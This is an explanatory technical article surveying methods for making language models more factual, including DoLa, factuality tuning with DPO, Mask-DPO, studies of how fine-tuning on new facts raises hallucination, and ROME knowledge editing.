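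Sakai and colleagues did not test written answers, and the newest models they tested date from 2024. It is unclear whether contrasting layers would help the much stronger open-weight models available in 2026.

### Using DoLa

DoLa is easy to try on an open-weight model, including one that has been fine-tuned. Tian and colleagues tested DoLa together with fine-tuning. It was once built into Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library. An older Hugging Face guide, *Generation strategies*, recommends contrasting with the higher layers for short answers and the lower layers for long reasoning, and advises against using DoLa on small models such as GPT-2.

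The guide's own example is not encouraging. When asked for the highest peak in the world, a model with 1.7 billion parameters correctly answers Mount Everest, but then wrongly adds that the mountain's Nepali name is "Himalaya" (it is Sagarmatha) and that it rises almost 9.5 kilometers above sea level (it rises about 8.85).

The code is now in a separate repository, *transformers-community/dola*, which Hugging Face uploaded in late August 2025. Since version 4.56 of the library, users have had to name that repository and give permission to run its code. They also need the model itself, because an API that returns log probabilities gives them only for the final prediction, not for the earlier layers.

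## Factuality tuning by Tian et al.

Factuality tuning trains a model further, whereas inference-time intervention and DoLa adjust a finished model while it generates text. Tian and colleagues trained the model on pairs of answers in which one had a smaller share of false claims than the other. The method needs no human labels because software generates, scores and pairs the answers. The scoring happens only during training, so the tuned model needs no probe or search engine when someone uses it.

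### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Suppose the prompt is "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma". The model writes ten biographies, and because it samples its tokens, they differ in which facts they mention and which they get right. GPT-3.5 then splits each biography into atomic claims. A scorer gives each claim a number from 0 to 1, and the average is the biography's score. A program then compares all 45 pairs of biographies, labels the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and drops ties.

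The training data for the paper's 2024 conference version covered 288 well-known people, with ten biographies each, and 150 medical conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. That gives up to 12,960 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers. The human checks behind FActScore cost about $4 per biography, so having people check all 2,880 biographies would have cost more than $11,000.

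Tian and colleagues built two main versions of the method, which differ only in how they score claims. FactTune-FS uses FActScore, in which a small fine-tuned Llama model checks whether Wikipedia supports each claim, so it works only where a reliable reference text exists. FactTune-MC ("model confidence") needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, LLaMA-7B answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 14 of the 20 answers to "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" are "cello", the score is 14/20 = 0.70.

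| | FactTune-FS | FactTune-MC |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Support in Wikipedia | Consistency of 20 answers |
| "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" | 1 | 0.70 |
| "Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute" | 0 | 0.70 |

FactTune-MC gives the flute claim and the cello claim the same score because both lead to the same question, and the score depends only on how consistently the model answers it. The method therefore rewards a biography for covering subjects on which the model is consistent, even if the biography gets one of them wrong. Language models tend to be right more often when they are more confident, so a model that learns to mention instruments and skip subjects it answers less consistently should still make fewer mistakes.

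The wording of the question also affects the score. If GPT-3.5 asked only "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the answers might be "basketball", which would lower the score even if the model knew that he plays the cello. A variant that needs less computation skips the questions and resamples the names and other key phrases in the original text. On LLaMA-7B, it gave a factual precision of 74% for biographies, compared with 82% for the version with questions.

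The conference version adds a third scorer, FactTune-EC ("expected confidence"), which sums the squares of the groups' shares. If the other six answers were all "violin", the score would be $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The score is the chance that a sampled answer is right if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

### The DPO loss

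Before using the pairs, Tian and colleagues trained the base model on all the sampled answers, good and bad. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the starting model for direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the average reward $r$ of a model's answers without moving the model too far from where it began:

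$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best possible model $\pi^*$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

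$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. DPO assumes that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the other answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Substituting the formula for the reward gives a loss that contains only the two models' probabilities:

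$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is how much training has changed the log probability of the preferred answer, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the other answer.

As an invented example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model gives the better biography a log probability of −120 and the worse one −115, so it is more likely to write the worse one. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both changes in log probability are 0 and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. After some training, the log probabilities are −114 and −123. The better biography has gained 6 and the worse one has lost 8, so the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.1 \times 14) \approx 0.22$, and the model is now more likely to write the better one.

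The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would be the same if the better biography had fallen by 4 and the worse one by 18, so DPO can make a preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected answer falls further.

DPO trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. Online reinforcement learning, which Meta later used for long factual answers, scores new answers throughout training and requires more computation.

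### Results against intervention and DoLa

The table gives the conference version's average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer, for 125 people and 100 medical conditions outside the training data. Tian and colleagues counted the claims with FActScore and used GPT-3.5 to remove correct but irrelevant claims from the medical totals. They trained ITI's probes on claims with FActScore labels, so ITI had the same kind of supervision as FactTune-FS.

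| Model and method | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, SFT only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| with ITI | 13.7 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| with DoLa | 12.4 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| FactTune-FS | 14.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| FactTune-MC | 9.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, SFT only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| with ITI | 13.3 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
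| with DoLa | 13.3 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| FactTune-FS | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| FactTune-MC | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-2-chat | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |

In all four comparisons, FactTune-FS produced more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than either ITI or DoLa. DoLa barely changed Llama 2's factual precision, which fits Da Silva and colleagues' finding that DoLa helps that model little.

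In the November 2023 preprint, the source of the best-known numbers, Tian and colleagues reported that FactTune-FS had a lower error rate (the share of claims that are incorrect) than Llama-2-chat. The rate was 58% lower for biographies (10.5% compared with 25.2%) and 40% lower for medical answers (21.7% compared with 36.4%). The conference version, which used test sets about twice as large, reports reductions of 53% and 50%, but its own error rates for biographies (22.6% and 12.0%) imply a reduction of 47%.

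These comparisons are between two versions of Llama 2. Meta trained Llama-2-chat to be helpful in general, while Tian and colleagues trained the FactTune-FS model on the same two kinds of prompt they used in the test. When they applied FactTune-FS to Llama-2-chat itself, the error rate fell by only about 21% for biographies and 13% for medical answers. Someone improving an existing chatbot should probably expect gains closer to these.

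Individual samples contain both corrections and remaining errors. After SFT alone, LLaMA-7B wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while both tuned versions correctly named Aden, in Yemen. But FactTune-FS wrote that Greta Gerwig received an Oscar nomination for her acting in *Lady Bird*, a film she directed and did not appear in.

Adding DoLa to a model that had already gone through FactTune-FS raised factual precision in three of four cases.

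| Tuned model | Biographies | Biographies with DoLa | Medical | Medical with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 81.2% | 83.1% | 74.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.0% | 87.3% | 80.9% | 83.0% |

Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods may be complementary. But most of the differences are small enough to be noise. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which tries to reproduce several such methods, scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts and got results 1.5 points apart on a similar measure.

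### Checks by people and GPT-4

Tian et al. used FActScore both to choose the training pairs for FactTune-FS and to evaluate the result, so the model could have learned to exploit the metric's weaknesses. For example, *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score for factual precision by stating ten times that he is a human.

To test for this, Tian and colleagues hired people to count the facts and errors in answers from LLaMA-7B before and after FactTune-FS. The table shows the share of facts that were correct.

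| Answers | People, before | People, after | FActScore, before | FActScore, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58% | 85% | 67% | 92% |
| Medical | 66% | 84% | 53% | 81% |

Human checkers also found a large improvement, although for medical answers it was 18 points rather than FActScore's 27. GPT-4's error counts closely tracked FActScore's. The human checkers assessed only 25 answers per model, using the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore. Their check shows that FActScore mostly judged answers correctly against Wikipedia, but it could not reveal errors in Wikipedia itself.

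### Lost facts and plainer style

FactTune-MC made LLaMA-7B's biographies more precise mainly by making them shorter. The average biography lost 4.1 incorrect claims and 3.8 correct ones. F1@K also counts recall, so it penalizes the loss of correct claims. With $K = 20$, about the number of claims in a biography before tuning, the averages give an F1@K of roughly 0.69 for the SFT model, 0.77 for FactTune-FS and 0.61 for FactTune-MC. In medical answers, by contrast, FactTune-MC raised the number of correct claims for both models.

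FactTune-FS also affected style. In the preprint, GPT-4 judged its answers less conversational than the SFT model's for 77.5% of 40 LLaMA-7B samples and 65.6% of 32 Llama 2 samples. The sentences were simpler, and biographies were no longer in chronological order. In the conference version, GPT-4 compared the fluency of 100 samples. It preferred FactTune-MC to the SFT model 75% of the time, but FactTune-FS only 33% of the time. FactTune-FS therefore improved accuracy more than FactTune-MC but made the writing less fluent by GPT-4's judgment. The plainer style may be more acceptable in a medical reference than in a chatbot.

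### Consistent errors

A model can also be consistently wrong. If LLaMA-7B named the violin in 18 of 20 answers, FactTune-MC would score the claim 0.90, higher than the 0.70 for a correct but less consistent "cello". Tian and colleagues assume that confidence is a good guide to correctness on average, and their results support this, since FactTune-MC raised factual precision for both models on both tasks. But FactTune-MC cannot correct a mistake that the model makes confidently, whereas FactTune-FS can if Wikipedia has the right answer and the model sometimes produces it.

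*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a more serious failure in which training a model on its own majority answers can help at first and then make it collapse, as it learns to produce whatever agrees with its other answers. FactTune-MC is less exposed to this because LLaMA-7B scores all the answers before DPO begins, and the scores do not change as the tuned model's answers become more uniform.

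Another objection is that resampling measures what a model tends to write, which may differ from the facts it has learned. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) therefore proposes asking the model whether its answer is correct and using its confidence in that judgment as the reward.

### Questions unlike the training data

Tian and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over from one task to the other. Training Llama-2-chat on medical pairs raised its precision on biographies from 77.4% to 79.6%, and training it on biographies raised its precision on medical answers from 61.9% to 63.5%. Each gain was less than half the gain from training on the matching task.

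In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of questions. They trained two chat models, each on about 2,700 pairs of biographies ranked by FActScore, and tested them on biographies, other open-ended prompts, short factual questions and questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The table shows factual precision for the first two tests and accuracy for the others, in percent.

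| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With DPO | With single-fact pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Open-ended prompts | 60.4 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Short questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 69.6 |

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With DPO | With single-fact pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.4 | 91.9 | 90.7 |
| Open-ended prompts | 69.1 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
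| False premises | 82.9 | 56.0 | 67.3 |
| Short questions | 74.3 | 70.2 | 77.3 |

DPO helped with biographies and slightly with other long answers, but both models got worse at short questions, and Llama 3 lost 27 points on prompts with false premises. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to training that changes the model too little. They counted the tokens that Llama 2 ranked differently after tuning and found nearly three times as many in biographies as in answers to the other open-ended prompts. Such a small change may explain the small gains on those prompts, but it is an odd explanation for a 27-point drop.

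Their remedy is to add pairs about single facts. They repeatedly asked the model whether a claim from one of its biographies was true, kept the claims it judged correctly only some of the time, and paired a right reply with a wrong one. These pairs restored accuracy on short questions but recovered only part of what Llama 3 had lost on false premises. Adding more biography pairs did not help, and it sharply reduced Llama 2's accuracy on short questions.

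Tian and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters and suggested that larger models and datasets might reduce hallucination further. Yuan and colleagues' models were about the same size, so neither group's experiments show whether tuning would help a much larger model as much.

### Mask-DPO

Most long answers contain both true and false sentences. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred answer, including its errors, and lowers the probability of everything in the rejected answer, including its true statements. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove the misleading parts from the loss. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its sentences, so they can leave out individual sentences:

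$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true in } y_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i)} \;-\; \beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in } y_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j)}\right)$$

Each sentence's probability depends on the prompt and the sentences before it, which the formula omits for brevity. Suppose the preferred biography correctly says Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris but calls him a flutist, while the rejected one correctly calls him a cellist but says he was born in Beijing. Ordinary DPO would make "flutist" more likely and "cellist" less likely. Mask-DPO ignores the sentences about his instrument, so it only makes "Paris" more likely and "Beijing" less likely.

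Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and ANAH-v2, a model trained to find hallucinations, labeled every sentence. For each question, they paired the answer that had the largest share of correct sentences with the answer that had the smallest. The table gives the results on 177 new questions, graded by ANAH-v2 and by FActScore, and on 183 biographies, graded only by FActScore.

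| Model | New questions, ANAH-v2 | New questions, FActScore | Biographies, correct claims | Biographies, incorrect claims | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.2% | 19.4% | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| with FactTune-FS | 56.8% | 22.7% | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| with DPO on ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4% | 23.4% | – | – | – |
| with Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |
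| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 53.4% | 21.9% | 23.6 | 31.6 | 40.5% |

Masking improved on ordinary DPO with the same labels by 9 points on ANAH-v2 and 2 points on FActScore. The total gain over the untuned model was 28 points on ANAH-v2 and 6 on FActScore. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the ANAH-v2 score is somewhat exaggerated because ANAH-v2 also produced the training labels. On biographies, Mask-DPO brought the small model's precision close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model, but with about half as many correct claims.

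The labels may encourage vagueness, because ANAH-v2 counts a sentence with no facts as correct. When asked about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the original model described the greenstone it is made from and how people carve it. The tuned model left out the material and wrote that the pendant's exact purpose is not well documented. The tuned model also lost 5 points on MATH, a test of math problems. Its scores on four other tests of reasoning and programming changed by similar or smaller amounts, and two of them rose.

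Two further experiments show what makes good training data. With only a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%, so variety of topics mattered more than the number of questions per topic. The final score was 77.5% when the model learned from its own answers and 59.4% when it learned from another model's. When the model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt, but the rejected ones without it, the score fell to 39.4%, below its score before training. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop. The preferred answers may also have contained facts new to the model, which can be risky to train on.

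Gu and colleagues argue that Mask-DPO changes a model's knowledge and not only how likely the model is to use it. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from the model before and after tuning, and kept the answer that ANAH-v2 scored highest. They reasoned that if the untuned model already had the same knowledge, its best answers should catch up with the tuned model's as the number of samples grows. With one sample, the untuned model scored 47.8% and the tuned model 70.7%. With 256, they scored 81.0% and 94.1%. The gap shrank from 23 points to 13, though the tuned model was by then close to the maximum. The gap could also persist because the tuned model writes vaguer sentences, so the experiment does not show that it has more knowledge.

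*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) criticizes Mask-DPO for needing a label for every sentence and for adding to the cost of training. Its method, F-DPO, needs only one label per answer, which marks the answer as factual or not. F-DPO swaps the two answers in a pair when the existing preference favors the less factual one, and adds a margin to the loss.

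### Combining imperfect metrics

All of these methods depend on automatic scores, which can be wrong. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found signs that superficial features of a summary influence many such scores. One response is to use several metrics and train only on the pairs where they agree.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) does this for one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The goal was to make the summaries faithful to the source document, not accurate about the world. The paper uses two metrics that take little compute. One measures how similar a summary is to its source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary.

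A choice is more likely to be right when both metrics agree on it. Suppose each metric picks the better summary 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs, and their shared choice is right in $0.64/0.68 \approx 94\%$ of those. In practice, the two metrics agreed on 63% to 73% of pairs. The benefit is smaller if both metrics tend to make the same mistakes.

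Ye and colleagues also made the two summaries in each pair nearly identical, for example by using the two most probable ones the model could find, so that differences in style would not obscure factual ones. They then trained four models with DPO and graded them with AlignScore, a metric they had not used to choose the pairs. On news articles, the score of BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models had less room to improve. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 82.5 to 83.2.

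Using both metrics was safer than using one, because a single metric sometimes lowered the score. Dropping the disputed pairs usually helped further, but for GPT-J on Reddit posts it reduced the score from 95.6 to 93.7. The more faithful summaries also left out details. In comparisons of overall quality, ChatGPT chose the summaries from before this training in seven of eight cases, often because they contained more information.

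Published gains also need independent checks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* re-examined FactAlign, a related method that trains in three rounds and mixes in preference data on general topics. The released model beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 2.7 points on F1@100, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. Training the much smaller gemma-2b without the general data lowered the score by 2.6 points. FactAlign's developers had also seen a slight decline when they left that data out.

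## Adding new facts to the weights

Factuality tuning mostly trains a model on answers it wrote itself, so it affects which facts the model states more than it adds new ones. A developer may also want to add facts, such as the details of a product that came out after pretraining. Fine-tuning the model on true statements about the product can add them, but it can also make the model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

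### Known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To find out which facts the model already knew, they first asked it each question ten times, each time after a different set of four example questions. They collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time, for a total of 170 per question, and then sorted the questions into four categories.

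| Category | The model's answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some sampled answers are right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

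Next, they built training sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs and varied only the share of Unknown facts. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training pairs, so training could not supply the missing answers. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant the model had become worse at using facts it had learned in pretraining. About a third of the test questions were Unknown, which is why even the best models scored below 50%.

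When half the training pairs were Unknown, the model learned the known pairs much faster than the Unknown ones. Test accuracy peaked at 43.0% when the model had learned most of the known pairs but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it reproduced every training answer, but test accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown pairs and trained on the rest, to check whether those pairs were harmful themselves or had only taken the place of more useful ones. Removing them made almost no difference with early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks (here after 5 to 10 passes). After 50 passes, the models trained without Unknown pairs did better, so the pairs themselves had done harm. Early stopping avoids most of this harm, but only because it ends training before the model has learned most of the new facts.

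The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for models trained on a single category.

| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stop | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

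After 50 passes on Unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions right, although it had answered them correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. The MaybeKnown facts, rather than the best-known ones, were the best training data. They taught the model to answer similar half-known questions more reliably.

A simple formula describes the overall pattern well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

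$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two terms count the known and Unknown pairs the model has learned so far. When half the set is Unknown and the model learns all of that half, the formula predicts a drop of 8.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4.2 points, which matches the observed fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. When every fact is Unknown, the formula predicts a loss of at most 8.3 points, but the model lost 11.7.

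The harm also spread to seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the loss of accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but the model then answered fewer than 60% of the questions overall.

### What a model guesses when it does not know

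One explanation is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model that cannot link a question to its answer can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best such "blind guess" is the single distribution of answers $P$ that minimizes the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

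$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$. Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to giving B and C half the probability each. A model trained with all four letters in both groups spread its guesses evenly instead.

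On trivia questions, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions also abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The effect of this training therefore depends on which questions are paired with "I don't know", not just how many.

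Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, may also give high scores to any unfamiliar claim if they learn from correct claims that they can't verify. Kang and colleagues compared a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers with one trained on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model they were tuning. Llama's answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to give such claims low scores. After training with it, Llama wrote biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for the other reward model and 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

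### More accurate training answers can make a model less accurate

Biographies written with the help of a search system are more accurate than those a model writes from memory. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they are also better training data for Llama 2 7B. The table shows factual precision, measured by FActScore, and the average number of claims per biography.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Precision | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
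|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on search-based biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring search-based biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the model reached 55.4% accuracy with search. Fine-tuning it on those more accurate biographies made it slightly less accurate than fine-tuning it on biographies it had written without search. DPO reduced accuracy much further. The model wrote about 48 claims per biography instead of 36, and nearly all of the additional claims were wrong. It seems to have learned to include as much detail as the search-based biographies without learning the facts. The two kinds of biography probably also differed in style, so new facts may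 not account for the whole drop.

FLAME ("factuality-aware alignment") therefore uses different training answers for different prompts. A model first decides whether a prompt calls for facts. "Give me a brief history of coffee" does, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. The pretrained model itself writes the training answers for factual prompts, and people write the rest. The DPO stage then combines ordinary preference pairs, which reward helpfulness, with pairs ranked by factual precision.

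On Llama 2 70B, FLAME raised precision on biographies from 42.3% with standard training to 47.9%. Incorrect claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, while correct ones rose slightly. On general prompts, an automatic judge chose FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so the model stayed about as helpful. The pretrained model, given five example biographies, had a higher precision of 53.1%, though it wrote far fewer correct claims (15.3 per biography, compared with 25.9 for FLAME). FLAME therefore reduced the loss of precision from training a model to be helpful, but didn't eliminate it.

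### Interference between similar names

Another possible explanation, besides guessing, is that new facts overwrite old ones, as Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the original effect on newer open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 (with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 new facts.

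To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million new facts reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, they also tried names that mixed the two, and the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

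They explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that links a key, the vector for a subject, to an answer. A training step that links Bergadena to Greece also changes the score for "Greece" when the question is about Milan:

$$\text{change in score} = g \times (k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}})$$

where $g$ is the strength of the push toward Greece. Similar names have similar keys, so the product is large and Milan may end up in Greece. A random code has a key unlike that of any city and leaves Milan almost untouched.

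Kaplan and colleagues take the result as evidence against the guessing explanation, because the model had to learn equally unfamiliar facts in both cases. The result doesn't rule out that explanation, since a model could learn to guess only about subjects whose names look like codes. The two explanations also mostly concern different errors. Kang and colleagues studied a model's answers about facts it hadn't learned, while Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts it had learned. Both effects could occur in the same model.

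Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation as a remedy. They first train the model briefly on known facts and save a copy. They then train it on the new facts, penalizing it when its token probabilities move away from those of the saved copy. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points instead of 15. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, leaving accuracy on them at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Attention-only training is therefore useful for teaching a style or format but not for adding knowledge.

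### When the lesson may not hold

The case against adding facts through ordinary fine-tuning rests on three premises:

1. Fine-tuning makes the training answer more likely whether or not the model already knew the fact.
2. If the fact is new, the model can reduce its loss by storing it or by learning to guess.
3. Storing new facts can damage facts about similar subjects, and a habit of guessing carries over to other unfamiliar questions.

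Even true training data can therefore increase hallucination, and fine-tuning is safer when it uses only facts already encoded in the model's weights. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied this idea when it fine-tuned Llama 3.

The third premise is the weakest, because the damage depends on the training method. Self-distillation avoided most of it. Pretraining itself adds facts to the weights, so training can store them. Continued pretraining, which trains a model on large amounts of ordinary text, may therefore do less damage than fine-tuning on a few thousand questions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged a model's knowledge of others, and that including old facts in the training data only partly helped.

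Varied wording might also help. Gekhman and colleagues presented each fact as a single question and repeated it up to 50 times, which is very different from seeing it worded differently in many articles. Their experiment also used only short questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier research and adds that most of it mixed several types of knowledge.

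Larger models may be more resistant. Kaplan and colleagues' theory predicts less forgetting when vectors have more dimensions and when the model is more confident in the old fact, but their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Llama 2 70B is a reason for caution, because its precision on biographies was lower after supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers (44.7%) than on its own (48.5%). The human answers also led it to write longer biographies, which may explain part of the difference.

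### Changing one fact with ROME

Knowledge editing tries to avoid side effects by calculating a small change to selected weights instead of training on examples. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Suppose one wants GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. (Researchers often test editing with false facts because the model can't already know them.)

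The first step is to find where the model retrieves the fact. Meng and colleagues added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the name did much to restore the answer, and most of that effect came from the multilayer perceptrons. ROME therefore treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of these perceptrons as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key $k_*$ is the average activation for "Space Needle" when various random texts precede it. An optimizer then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".

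The new weights are

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit takes full effect for the Space Needle. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in Wikipedia text and helps protect them from the edit. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the edit doesn't affect a landmark whose key is at right angles to $k_*$. If a landmark's key has a dot product of 0.3 with $k_*$, its output moves 30% as far toward Paris as the Space Needle's does. The side effects thus depend on how similar the keys are, as they do in fine-tuning.

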